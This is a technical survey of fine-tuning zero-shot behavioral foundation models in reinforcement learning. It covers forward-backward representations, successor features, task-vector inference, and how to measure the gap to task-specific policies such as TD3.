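# Fine-tuning zero-shot behavioral foundation models to match task-specific policies

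## How a zero-shot policy is produced, and the saving claimed for it

A behavioral foundation model (BFM) is a set of neural networks that represents many ways to act in one environment, usually a simulated robot and its surroundings. Its developers train it before they know what task it will be used for. Once there is a task, specified by a reward function that scores each situation, a short calculation selects one of these behaviors, which can be used without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. The selected behavior is usually adequate, but usually worse than that of an agent trained for that task alone. More training can narrow the gap, but it uses compute, and saving compute on each new task was a large part of the reason for building the model.

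The idea builds on the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) extended it from counting visits to states to adding up features of states. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) removed the need to supply those features. The field borrows vocabulary from language models. For example, *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) describes a few reward-labelled examples as a prompt, to which the pretrained model responds with a behavior.

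### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and scoring the results. At each time step, the environment is in a *state* (for a robot, its joint angles and velocities), and the agent takes an *action* (a target for each motor). The environment then moves to a next state and returns a number, the *reward*. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives an action for each state. A state, an action and the state that followed make up a *transition*. Transitions contain no reward, so researchers can record millions of them before choosing a task for the robot. Reward-agnostic pretraining uses such records.

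The agent aims for a high *return*, the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, in which the *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98, a reward fifty steps away counts for a little over a third of its undiscounted value. The *Q-function* of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Choosing the action with the highest Q in every state gives a policy at least as good as the original. Repeating the two steps, computing the Q-function (evaluation) and choosing the best actions (improvement), leads to an optimal policy under suitable conditions. The forward-backward method relies on the fact that a policy cannot be improved further if it already picks the best action according to its own Q-function.

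A robot's actions are continuous, so a program can't try them all and pick the best. Most algorithms in this field instead train two networks, a *critic* that estimates Q and an *actor* that outputs an action for which the critic's estimate is high. TD3, the usual task-specific comparison, is one of these algorithms. It trains its critic by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate at one state to match the reward just received plus the discounted estimate at the next state.

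In *online* training, the agent gathers new transitions as it learns, while in *offline* training it has only a fixed dataset. An offline agent can estimate the value of an action missing from the dataset, but it can't try the action to check the estimate. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that forward-backward models overestimate the value of such actions, and more so when the dataset is small or narrow.

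### Separating the environment from the reward

Suppose a robot has learned to run and its owner now wants it to crouch. Its body and the floor have not changed, yet the critic's numbers are worthless, because each of them blends two things: where the policy will take the robot, and what the old reward paid for being there. The *successor measure* keeps the first and leaves out the second. For a policy π, a starting state s and a first action a, it gives for any set X of states the expected discounted number of visits to X:

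M(s, a, X) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ₊₁ is in X), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

If the reward depends only on the state reached, then Q is the sum over states of visits times reward. With finitely many states, M is a matrix and the reward is a vector r, so Q = M·r. The same matrix can be used to evaluate the policy on any such reward.

No computer can store such a matrix for a humanoid whose state is a list of several hundred real numbers. *Successor features* are a cheaper summary. Let φ(s) be a vector of d features of a state, and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = φ(s)·z, where z is a vector of d weights. Then:

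Q(s, a) = E[r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …]

= E[φ(s₁)·z + γ φ(s₂)·z + γ² φ(s₃)·z + …]

= E[φ(s₁) + γ φ(s₂) + γ² φ(s₃) + …]·z

= ψ(s, a)·z

The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step. The remaining factor, ψ, is the expected discounted sum of future features under the policy. As Barreto and colleagues point out, ψ satisfies the same recursion as an ordinary Q-function, with features in place of rewards, so existing methods for training a critic can also train ψ.

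Suppose there are two features, forward speed and torso height, and two actions. Under some policy, the first action leads to discounted totals of 40 for speed and 12 for height, and the second leads to 30 and 20. If the reward is speed plus half of height, the first action has a Q-value of 46 and the second has 40. If the reward changes to a fifth of speed plus twice the height, the Q-values become 32 and 46. The second action is now preferred, and computing each new Q-value took only two multiplications and an addition.

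This evaluates one fixed policy on a new reward but does not produce the best policy for that reward, because ψ still assumes that the robot returns to the fixed policy after the first action. Barreto and colleagues addressed this with a library of policies trained on earlier tasks, from which the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value under any policy. A BFM replaces the library with a continuous family of policies. Its networks take z as an extra input, so each *task vector* z selects its own policy π_z with its own successor features ψ(s, a, z). Pretraining pushes π_z towards the action that maximizes ψ(s, a, z)·z, which trains it for the reward φ·z. Because the algorithm draws new values of z throughout pretraining, the agent does receive rewards, though invented ones, which is why Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) call this "pseudo reward-free" in *A Unified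 Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*.

When a real reward r turns up, the user needs the z that fits it best. This is ordinary linear regression. The user takes a sample of states, labels each with its reward, and solves

z = argmin E[(r(s) − φ(s)·z)²] = (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E[φr]

With fifty features, that means solving fifty linear equations in fifty unknowns. The policy π_z for this z is the *zero-shot policy*, and φ·z is the *projected reward*, the linear combination of the features closest to r. The zero-shot policy is optimal for r if pretraining was perfect and the projected reward equals r. When the projected reward differs from r, the selected policy is for a related task, which is one reason inference errs.

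The quality of the zero-shot policy depends on the features. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) gives an example in which two features are enough. On a ring of n positions, the obvious way to represent the task "go to position k" is with one feature for each position, but the cosine and sine of the angle are enough to yield exactly optimal policies for reaching any position. The paper also shows that features can describe a state well and still be useless for representing tasks. In a flat maze, the coordinates x and y fully specify the agent's location, but a weighted sum of them can only reward going further in some direction, not stopping at a point in the middle.

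### Forward-backward representations

The forward-backward (FB) method of Touati and Ollivier gets its features from the dynamics themselves. It trains two networks. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a task vector and returns d numbers. The backward network B takes a state and also returns d numbers. (The original version gave B an action as well.) Training makes their inner product approximate the successor measure:

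M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′), for the policy π_z

taken relative to how often s′ occurs in the data. F summarizes where an agent in state s is heading, B summarizes how one arrives at s′, and a large product means that the second state is easy to get to from the first. The policy is defined through F: in each state, π_z takes the action that maximizes F(s, a, z)·z.

The argument that this yields optimal policies is short. Suppose that the states are finite in number and that the factorization is exact.

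1. For any policy and any reward, Q = M·r.
2. Putting in the factorization for π_z gives Q = F_z·(B·r), where B·r is a vector of d numbers.
3. Nothing so far has tied z to the reward. Now choose z = B·r. The Q-function of π_z on reward r becomes F_z·z.
4. But π_z, by its definition, takes the action that maximizes F_z·z. It therefore takes the best action according to its own Q-function, and a policy that does so is optimal.

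With data in place of matrices, B·r becomes the mean of each labelled state's B multiplied by its reward, z = E[r(s)B(s)]. If the task is to reach one known state g, then z is B(g). The averaging formula is a case of the regression above. Touati and colleagues showed that F contains the successor features of a rescaled B, φ = (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹B. When this φ is substituted into the regression formula, the matrices cancel, leaving E[rB].

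The training loss contains no task reward. A training step draws a task vector z, a transition from s to s′ by action a, and an unrelated state s⁺ from the same dataset. It then lowers

(F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(s⁺))² − 2 F(s, a, z)·B(s′)

where a′ is the action π_z would take in s′ and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The squared term makes predictions from s agree with discounted predictions from the state that came next. The second term raises the prediction for the state that the agent actually reached. Every transition reaches some state, so every transition teaches something, whereas an agent learning from a sparse reward may go a long time without a signal. For continuous actions an actor network learns to maximize F(s, a, z)·z, with that product serving as its critic.

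The proof assumed an exact factorization. Zheng and colleagues proved that in a finite environment this requires d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, and that with a smaller d the predicted Q-values are arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. Practical models use only tens or hundreds of dimensions. Touati and Ollivier had already acknowledged in 2021 that a vector of d numbers must lose some information about the reward, and that a method that plans for every task may not be the best on any particular one. They suggested fine-tuning by adding to F·z a small network that starts at zero and is trained on the actual reward, though they did not need it in their own experiments.

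### HILP, PSM and FB-CPR

Three other pretraining methods recur in the fine-tuning literature. One is HILP, from *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (Park, Kreiman and Levine, 2024). It learns features in which the straight-line distance between two states should equal the smallest number of steps from one to the other, then trains policies to travel as far as possible in every direction z of that space. The fit can only be approximate because distance is symmetric and the number of steps often is not. For example, falling over takes fewer steps than getting up.

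Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024) introduced the proto successor measure (PSM) in *Proto Successor Measure*. They proved that the successor measure of any policy is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions plus a fixed offset, so only the weights depend on the policy. In their toy environment, with two states and two actions, two weights describe every possible behavior, and four inequalities define which pairs of weights are valid. Finding the best policy for a reward then becomes a constrained search over weights. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) instead use PSM as a source of features and infer z by regression, as they do for HILP.

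FB-CPR adds human motion data to FB. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a humanoid, a body so unstable that undirected exploration rarely produces anything useful. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the states a policy visits from those in a motion-capture collection, and the actor is trained to maximize F·z plus a weighted bonus for resembling the recordings. The collection holds 8,902 training motions, about 29 hours, with body positions but no actions or rewards. Unlike the other methods, which usually train offline, FB-CPR gathers its own experience online.

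### The test beds

The DeepMind Control Suite has simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a quadruped, with tasks such as standing, running and jumping. The ExORL datasets contain transitions that exploration algorithms collected in these environments. HumEnv is Tirinzoni and colleagues' simulated humanoid, with a 358-dimensional state, a 69-dimensional action and 45 reward functions for testing. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must walk to a given spot in a maze. OGBench is a collection of offline datasets for goal-reaching tasks, including crossing mazes and moving objects with a robot arm.

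### The saving, as its proponents put it

Touati and colleagues object that ordinary reinforcement learning has to train an agent from scratch for each new reward function, using many reward samples. An agent with a learned model of the world avoids the retraining but has to plan again for each reward. The researchers want a zero-shot agent to perform well on any reward immediately, with "only a minimal amount of extra computation to process a task description". The developer pretrains the agent once, and each later task requires only a regression.

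In their experiments on the Control Suite's walker, cheetah and quadruped, that regression was small, using 50 features and 10,000 reward-labelled states per task. Across these bodies and a maze, FB averaged 81% of the score of TD3 trained offline on the same data with rewards added.

The difference is larger for the humanoid. Tirinzoni and colleagues report a budget of 30 million interaction steps for online training, which at 30 steps a second is more than eleven days of simulated movement. TD3 has to train from scratch for each of the 45 rewards. FB-CPR was pretrained once and then needed about 12 seconds per reward: 7 to label stored states, 3 to infer z, and 2 to run the policy for an episode. A planner with access to the true simulator earned about 18% more reward than FB-CPR but took at least half an hour for one ten-second episode. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that these timings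 depend on the implementation, but no plausible tuning would cut half an hour to 12 seconds. However, FB-CPR reached only 61% of TD3's performance.

Training separately for N tasks takes N full training runs, while a BFM takes one pretraining run plus N inferences, each of which uses so little compute that N hardly affects the total. Whether the BFM saves compute depends on how many tasks share the pretraining and on whether each task needs only inference. Fine-tuning for every task breaks the second condition, because it adds training that grows with N. Di Ventura and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from zero-shot learning by definition, along with planning and "substantial computation". They admit that the last phrase is vague, and propose a strict standard that the compute needed to extract a policy should not grow with the number of policies the model encodes. Inference in FB and HILP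 meets that standard, but PSM's original search does not.

The number of tasks can be larger than it looks, because people seldom write the right reward the first time. Tirinzoni and colleagues had 50 people compare clips of TD3 and FB-CPR on the same tasks. TD3 had collected more reward, but the raters judged the two about equally successful at the reward-based tasks and found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases, against 4% for TD3. The researchers attribute this to underspecified rewards, which specified forward motion at a certain speed but left out everything else a person would take for granted. FB-CPR's natural movement comes from the motion-capture data, and the comparison does not test the benefit of inference that takes little compute. It does show that a policy can score high without doing what the designer had in mind, and a designer who sees that will want to change the reward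 and try again.

Revising the reward requires another full training run with TD3, but only another regression, or less, with a BFM. Touati and Ollivier showed that one can add forbidden places to a navigation task after pretraining by subtracting vectors: z = B(goal) − λ ΣB(forbidden places), where λ sets how strongly to avoid them. Their agents avoided the forbidden regions in a maze and in the video game Ms. Pacman. A user unsure how large λ should be can try ten values in the time it takes to watch ten episodes. Revising the reward this quickly is probably the most persuasive use of a zero-shot model, but fine-tuning the weights could make it slower, since weights adjusted to one version of a reward may need adjusting again for the next.

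## Choosing a task-specific policy to compare with and measuring the gap

A zero-shot policy that scores 600 on a task may be close to the best the robot can do, or far from it. To find out, researchers train a task-specific policy and compare the two scores. Researchers commonly obtain the task-specific policy in one of four ways, and the right one depends on what they want to know.

### Four ways to obtain the task-specific policy

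The task-specific policy can be trained offline, for example with TD3, on the BFM's data with the task's rewards added. Since both agents learn from the same transitions, most of the difference in score should come from the BFM having to learn for every reward at once. The compute per task differs, however. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) reports that a single-task agent took about 4 GPU-hours to learn one task, and that FB took about as long to learn all the tasks of one robot.

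Touati and colleagues use offline TD3 as a rough guide to the best performance a dataset allows. But an offline algorithm can fail on data that contain a solution, so TD3's score is not an upper limit. Jeen and colleagues trained several agents on 100,000 random transitions from a four-room maze. On the task of reaching a goal in the top-left room, offline TD3 scored 0 out of 1,000, while goal-conditioned IQL, which is designed for reaching goals, scored 925. FB failed at the task with a score of 18, even though it scored higher than TD3.

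Online training to convergence removes the limits of the dataset. The agent practises the task in the simulator until its score stops rising, which gives a fair idea of what the robot can achieve under that reward. Comparing a BFM with this policy estimates how much room for improvement is left. The comparison is less useful for finding out what is wrong with the BFM, because the online agent learns only one task and collects data suited to it. A large gap could mean that the BFM needs a better algorithm or better data.

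A third option is to train an agent from scratch for the same number of steps as the fine-tuning. This tests whether the pretrained model is a better starting point than random weights. Zheng and colleagues ran this comparison on two tasks, where the fine-tuned policies learned faster than TD3 but ended at about the same score. Jeen ran an offline version in his thesis and found that after 250,000 learning steps the fine-tuned models did no better than new ones. The comparison is weak when the number of steps is small, because the new agent may have learned so little that almost any pretrained policy will beat it. It also leaves out the resources used for pretraining.

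The last option is a purpose-built specialist, such as a policy whose reward, training schedule and network were all designed for climbing stairs. This comparison helps someone decide which system to install on a robot, but it can't show what caused the difference in score, because the two systems differ in so many ways. A specialist may also do poorly on tasks it wasn't designed for. Goal-conditioned IQL needs a goal state, so for the walking and standing tasks Jeen and colleagues gave it the single state with the highest reward. It did worse on these tasks than every zero-shot method they tried.

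### The share of the gap closed

A common way to report a gain from adaptation is as a percentage of the zero-shot score. Sikchi and colleagues do this for ReLA and LoLA, two methods that adjust the task vector by interaction. Such a percentage leaves out how much there was to gain. The following measure includes it:

share of gap closed = (adapted − zero-shot) / (task-specific − zero-shot)

Suppose fine-tuning raises a score from 600 to 720, an improvement of 20%. If the task-specific policy scores 900, fine-tuning has closed 120 points of the 300-point gap, or 40%. If the task-specific policy scores 750, the same 120 points close 80% of the gap. The share of the gap closed is 0 if adaptation left the score unchanged and 1 if the adapted policy matches the task-specific policy's score. It is negative if adaptation made the policy worse, as often happens early in weight fine-tuning.

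The share of the gap closed does not change when every score rises by the same amount, which is an advantage over the other usual figure, the zero-shot score as a percentage of the task-specific score. Suppose the designer adds one point to the reward at each of an episode's 1,000 steps. Every policy's score rises by 1,000, though no policy behaves differently. A zero-shot policy that scored 600 against the task-specific policy's 900, or 67%, now scores 1,600 against 1,900, or 84%. The share of the gap closed stays at 40% because the extra 1,000 points cancel in the subtractions.

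The share becomes unreliable when the gap is small. Scores vary between training runs, so the task-specific score could easily be off by 30 points. If the true score is 900, such an error moves the share from 40% to between 36% and 44%. If the true score is 750, the share could be anywhere from 67% to 100%. If the task-specific policy scores no higher than the zero-shot policy, there is no gap to close and the formula is meaningless.

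Averaging over tasks raises a similar problem. Suppose fine-tuning closes 120 points of a 300-point gap on one task and all of a 20-point gap on another. The mean of the two shares is 70%, but fine-tuning has closed only 140 of the 320 total points, or 44%. Both figures are correct; they differ because the mean of the shares gives each task equal weight, including tasks with almost nothing to gain.

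### Gaps measured against task-specific training

For years, the main evidence that zero-shot policies come close to task-specific ones was Touati and colleagues' report that FB reached 81% of offline TD3's score. They trained each method on three datasets with ten random seeds, divided each score by that of offline TD3 on the same task and dataset, and averaged the percentages. On the dataset from RND, an exploration algorithm that seeks out states where its predictions are poor, FB reached 85%. The next-best method across all the datasets, successor features built on a different set of learned features, reached 74%. They also trained TD3 online, but calculated the percentages from the offline runs. The 81% therefore measures how much FB loses by learning for every reward instead of one from the same data, but not how much better the robot could do if it weren't limited to that data.

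Percentages can also mislead, as one of the three datasets shows. Touati and colleagues note that on data from an exploration algorithm called Proto, offline TD3 did badly on every quadruped task, and dividing by its low scores pushed one of the competing methods far up the ranking. On the task of making the quadruped stand, FB scored 815 with the RND data and 287 with the Proto data, but 287 can look respectable as a percentage if the task-specific agent also scores low.

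Jeen and colleagues tested FB with scarce data, keeping only 100,000 transitions from each of three exploration datasets. On 17 tasks with a walker, a quadruped, a maze and a robot arm called Jaco, FB scored 80% of offline TD3, close to the earlier result. They then built a variant, VC-FB, that lowers FB's value estimates for actions missing from the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a single-task offline algorithm, does this for one reward, whereas VC-FB does it for all the task vectors drawn in training. VC-FB had an overall score of 148, against 99 for FB, and reached 120% of CQL. The researchers call it surprising that an agent that learned without rewards beat one that had them.

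The task-specific agent, CQL, was easy to beat when data was scarce, so beating it does not mean that VC-FB performed well. On the walker's standing task, with 100,000 transitions from RND, CQL scored 386 and VC-FB 624, while plain FB scored 928 with the full RND dataset. On the full datasets, Jeen and colleagues compared the FB variants only with one another, and VC-FB's advantage nearly disappeared (267 against 256).

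In their detailed scores, the gap also depends on the choice of single-task algorithm. With 100,000 transitions from the exploration algorithm DIAYN, their scores on the five quadruped tasks average 323 for FB, 186 for CQL and 487 for offline TD3. Both single-task agents had the same data and rewards, yet FB's average is 174% of CQL's and 66% of TD3's. Someone who compared FB only with CQL could conclude that there is no gap.

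Narrow data gave the opposite result. The D4RL datasets come from agents learning one task, such as running forward, so they contain little else. Jeen and colleagues trained on these datasets and tested on the same task. FB reached only 10% of CQL's score, and VC-FB about two-thirds. By comparison, FB scored 20% below offline TD3 on the small exploration datasets. The researchers suspect that the penalty on unseen actions needs more careful tuning on narrow data.

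For the humanoid, Tirinzoni and colleagues reported that FB-CPR reaches 61% of the score of TD3 agents trained online. Two differences besides the number of tasks probably widen this gap. Each TD3 agent could collect data for its own task, and FB-CPR gives up some reward to move like the people in its motion recordings. The planner with access to the simulator reaches about 72% of TD3's score. Fine-tuning that raised FB-CPR to the planner's level would close the whole gap to the planner but only 28% of the gap to TD3.

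### Differences between zero-shot scores

The zero-shot score appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so it matters at least as much as the task-specific score. In February 2026, Zheng and colleagues noted that earlier papers "reported inconsistent results" on the same benchmarks. They therefore reimplemented seven methods and trained them all under one protocol, with eight random seeds for most domains and four for those with camera images.

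Besides FB and HILP, the comparison includes four methods that differ mainly in how they learn features. The Laplacian method favours features that change little from one state to the next. BYOL-γ and TD-JEPA learn features by predicting the features of later states, and ICVF learns which states an agent would pass through on the way to various goals. One-step FB, the researchers' simplification of FB, learns the successor measure only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each task vector.

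The table gives mean zero-shot scores, out of 1,000 for the walker, cheetah and quadruped and out of 250 for Jaco. The other rows, from OGBench, are success rates in percent.

| Domain | Laplacian | BYOL-γ | TD-JEPA | ICVF | HILP | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 228 | 227 | 316 | 619 | 393 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 125 | 127 | 185 | 187 | 116 | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 462 | 496 | 461 | 546 | 352 | 246 | 645 |
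| Jaco | 3 | 3 | 13 | 23 | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| AntMaze, large | 9 | 21 | 14 | 23 | 34 | 25 | 30 |
| AntMaze, teleport | 3 | 16 | 4 | 29 | 19 | 16 | 11 |
| Single cube | 6 | 13 | 8 | 13 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Scene | 4 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Single cube, from images | – | 11 | 13 | – | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Scene, from images | – | 3 | 11 | – | 4 | 13 | 16 |

No method is best, or even reliably good, in every domain. ICVF is far ahead on the walker but scores half as much as one-step FB on the cheetah. One-step FB leads on the quadruped but almost never succeeds in moving a cube. HILP does best on the cube, possibly because it learns distances to goals, which Zheng and colleagues suggest helps when the reward only marks success. Some methods' scores also vary a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 108 points for HILP on the walker and 115 for TD-JEPA on the quadruped.

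The table contains no task-specific policies, so it gives the scores before fine-tuning but not the gap that fine-tuning would have to close. Those starting scores are also in doubt, because they are well below the FB scores that Touati and colleagues published for the same tasks, also with RND data. The published scores average 654 for the walker, 513 for the cheetah and 606 for the quadruped, compared with 400, 271 and 246 in the new results, although both groups used five million transitions, a million training steps and 50 features.

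In a third measurement for the walker, Jeen and colleagues' FB scores on the full RND dataset average 639, almost the same as the older result. They copied the older network design exactly, which suggests that the design accounts for much of the difference. Touati and colleagues normalize the inputs in each network's first layer and process the task vector together with the state before combining it with the action. They found training unstable without this separate processing. Zheng and colleagues' FB networks have no layer normalization. The design is only a likely explanation, since none of these groups changed it alone and measured the effect on the score.

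The papers also differ in how they tune settings and report scores. Touati and colleagues adjusted their settings by hand on the walker and reused them on the cheetah and quadruped. Zheng and colleagues tuned several settings separately for each domain, which should have raised their scores. Tuning this way also makes the results harder to apply to a new robot, whose owner may not have test tasks to tune on. For each dataset and robot, Jeen and colleagues reported results from the point in training with the best overall score, whereas Zheng and colleagues averaged the last three evaluations. Choosing the best point gives a higher number, and finding it requires testing on the tasks.

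For example, suppose that a task-specific walker policy scores 800 and a fine-tuned one scores 700. Fine-tuning has closed 75% of the gap if it started from Zheng and colleagues' score of 400, but 32% if it started from Touati and colleagues' 654. The final policy is equally good in both cases, but the weaker starting point makes the fine-tuning look more than twice as effective.

Better pretraining can also close part of the gap before fine-tuning. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, changed only the task vectors used in pretraining. The usual method draws most or all of them at random. They instead took stretches of recorded behavior, summed the discounted features along each one, and used the direction of the resulting vector. Zero-shot scores rose by 20% on average over several environments and pretraining methods.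 In the earlier example, a 20% rise would take the score from 600 to 720, which equals the entire gain attributed to fine-tuning there.

A claim that fine-tuning closes some share of the gap is hard to interpret without the zero-shot, fine-tuned and task-specific scores. The zero-shot score should come from the best pretrained model available, since otherwise some of the gain may only make up for poor pretraining. The task-specific score should also come from a strong policy, because a weak one makes the gap look smaller than it is.

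## Finding out why the zero-shot policy falls short

Suppose a humanoid is asked to walk in a crouch but walks upright instead. The features may not capture how low the torso is, so the crouching reward looks like a reward for plain walking. Pretraining may have left the policy for this task vector half-trained. The recorded data may contain hardly any crouching. Or there may be no task vector that selects a crouching policy. These failures look alike on video, but some need only a better task vector, while others need new data or new weights, which take far more compute per task.

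### Rewards that the features cannot express

Imagine an environment with four states that occur equally often in the data. States 1 and 2 both have the features (1, 0), and states 3 and 4 both have (0, 1). The task pays 1 in state 1 and nothing elsewhere, so the reward is (1, 0, 0, 0). The regression that infers the task vector needs two averages:

E[φφᵀ] is a diagonal matrix with entries ½ and ½, because each feature equals 1 in half of the states.

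E[φr] = (¼, 0), because only state 1 contributes.

Dividing one by the other gives z = (0.5, 0), so the projected reward is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). This is the closest fit the features allow, but it doesn't distinguish state 1 from state 2. A policy that stays in state 2 forever is optimal for the projected reward but earns nothing on the real task.

The result is worse for the reward (1, −1, 0, 0). States 1 and 2 contribute ¼ and −¼, which cancel, so z = (0, 0). The projected reward is then zero everywhere, and every policy is optimal for it. Sikchi and colleagues describe this as the extreme case, in which the projection carries no information about the task. In practice, a random sample of states is rarely perfectly balanced, so the regression usually returns a tiny vector instead of zero. Many implementations then rescale z to a fixed length, which turns this sampling noise into a full-length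 vector for an arbitrary task.

In the first example, the projection discards the residual reward (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). A policy's true Q-function is the sum of its Q-functions for the projected and residual rewards. The pretrained model supplies only the projected part, so ReLA, a method by Sikchi and colleagues, trains a small extra critic for the residual part.

To check for this problem, a user can compare the projected and true rewards on labelled states that the regression did not use. A poor fit is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the policy is bad or that the family lacks a better one. Suppose the agent starts in state 4. Going left takes it through state 1 to state 3, where it stays. Going right takes it to state 2, where it stays. Left is better, since it earns a reward of 1 and right earns nothing. But with z = (0.5, 0) and a discount of 0.98, the predicted return is 0.5 for left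 and 25 for right, because the projected reward in state 2 is 0.5 at every step. The zero-shot policy therefore goes right. With z = (0, 1), the projected reward is zero in state 1 and fits the true reward much worse. But it is positive in state 3, so the agent goes left and collects the true reward on the way.

So the best task vector is not always the one that fits the reward best. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, give a bound that explains why. Let M* be the discounted visits to each state under the best policy for the true reward r, and M̂ the visits under the best policy for the projected reward r̂. The return lost by following the second policy is the sum over states of (M* − M̂)·r. The same sum with r̂ in place of r can't be positive, because no policy earns more of the projected reward than the second one.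 Subtracting it therefore gives an upper limit, the sum of (M* − M̂)·(r − r̂), and so

return lost ≤ (total difference in visits) × (largest error in the reward)

If either factor is zero, the loss is zero. Regression reduces only the reward error, while the vector (0, 1) in the example succeeds because it selects a policy with the right visits. The bound can be very loose. For the policy that goes right, it is 50, while the actual loss is 1. The bound also assumes that pretraining succeeded, so that the selected policy is optimal for the projected reward.

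Tu and colleagues emphasize another weakness of regression. It minimizes the total error, so common states affect the result more than rare ones, even if the reward is in the rare ones. If the reward in the example changes to (1, 0, 0.1, 0), and state 1 makes up only 1% of the data while state 2 makes up 49%, the regression gives z = (0.02, 0.05). The agent then heads for states 3 and 4, where it can earn at most 0.1 per step. With equal frequencies, z would be (0.5, 0.05), and the agent would head for states 1 and 2.

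In that case only the inference is at fault, because both vectors use the same features and policies. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) also argues that part of the gap can come from how a policy is selected, not only from what the pretrained model can express. Tu and colleagues' inference rule, which leaves every network frozen, improved performance on 18 of 20 Control Suite tasks and 42 of 45 HumEnv tasks. If no task vector does well, the remedy is either to pretrain again for new features or to train weights for the task.

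### The dimension an exact model would need

Di Ventura and colleagues point out that FB in theory avoids this limit because it does not start from fixed features. The obstacle is size, since Zheng and colleagues showed that an exact model needs at least one dimension for every state-action pair.

The argument compares the ranks of two matrices. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to another under some policy. Up to a constant factor, the successor measure is M = (I − γP)⁻¹. The inverse exists because no nonzero vector x satisfies x = γPx. Each entry of Px is a weighted average of entries of x, and γ is less than 1, so the largest entry of γPx is smaller in absolute value than the largest entry of x. M is invertible, so with n state-action pairs its rank is n. A product of F and B built from vectors of d numbers has rank at most d, so it can equal M only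 if d is at least n.

If rewards depend only on the state, an FB model needs only one dimension per state to be exact. But a robot's joint angles vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and every practical FB model is an approximation.

When d is below n, B must map some nonzero reward to z = 0, as the features did with (1, −1, 0, 0). The model then predicts a Q-value of zero for every action. Multiplying that reward by 1,000 multiplies the true Q-values by 1,000 but leaves the prediction at zero. Zheng and colleagues use this scaling to prove that the error can be arbitrarily large.

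The result is less damaging than it sounds. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 does not change which policy is best, or what fraction of the possible return a bad policy loses. The proof shows that every finite model fails on some rewards, but it does not show that anyone would want to use those rewards. A model can also choose the best actions even when its value estimates are inaccurate. On Touati and colleagues' ring of n positions, two features were enough to produce an optimal policy for reaching each position, although representing the values exactly would require many more.

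The evidence that adding dimensions helps is poor. Zheng and colleagues tried between 25 and 512 dimensions for one-step FB and found no consistent improvement. Bendib and colleagues tried up to 1,000 with several standard methods. Scores often fell quickly beyond 100 dimensions, and on the cheetah and walker they dropped almost to failure at 750 and 1,000. More dimensions let the features represent more rewards, but they also mean that pretraining has to learn a larger family of policies.

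### Policies that pretraining left unfinished

Bendib and colleagues attribute the collapse to the random task vectors used in pretraining. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random direction has almost nothing to do with the few directions in which the robot's behavior can vary. All policies then earn nearly the same return on the invented task, and training can't tell good from bad. For task vectors of length 1, they prove that the variance in return between policies, averaged over tasks, is

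(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where the λs measure how much the achievable feature totals vary in each direction. If the robot's possible behaviors keep the sum roughly constant, going from 50 to 1,000 dimensions divides the variance by 20. Shrinking returns may not be the whole explanation, because some implementations, including those of Sikchi and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, scale z to length √d, which cancels the division by d.

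The 20% gain from their data-based task vectors is nevertheless good evidence that pretraining leaves policies unfinished. They trained the features first and then froze them, so neither the features nor the data can explain the gain. The new task vectors did better in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equally well in the other two. Mixing the random tasks back in generally lowered the scores.

FB is also difficult to train because its target keeps changing. F determines the policy, and the policy determines the visits that F is supposed to predict. In ordinary policy evaluation, the policy is fixed, and each update shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous value. Such an update is a contraction, so repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting guess.

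Zheng and colleagues proved that the FB update is not a contraction. Rotating all the vectors in F and B by the same angle leaves the inner products F·B unchanged, so the rotated pair makes the same predictions as the original. But z is not rotated, so F·z can favor different actions. After one update, the two pairs predict the visits of different policies, and the distance between their predictions has grown from zero to a positive number. This rules out the usual proof that training converges, but they leave open whether it does converge.

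Zheng and colleagues then tested convergence in an environment small enough to calculate the right answers. The agent starts in state 0. One action keeps it there, and the other two lead to states 1 and 2, which it can never leave. Three states and three actions make nine state-action pairs, so they used nine dimensions, the minimum for an exact solution. They also calculated the successor measures exactly instead of estimating them from samples. Any error therefore couldn't come from too few dimensions or missing data.

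After 100,000 gradient steps, FB still had a squared error of 0.04 in the successor measure. Its policies had a divergence of 0.01 from the optimal ones, where zero would mean they were identical. Doubling a reward and then adding a constant should change the Q-values in the same way, but FB's were off by a squared error of 0.0001. One-step FB brought all its errors below 0.0000001 within 40,000 steps.

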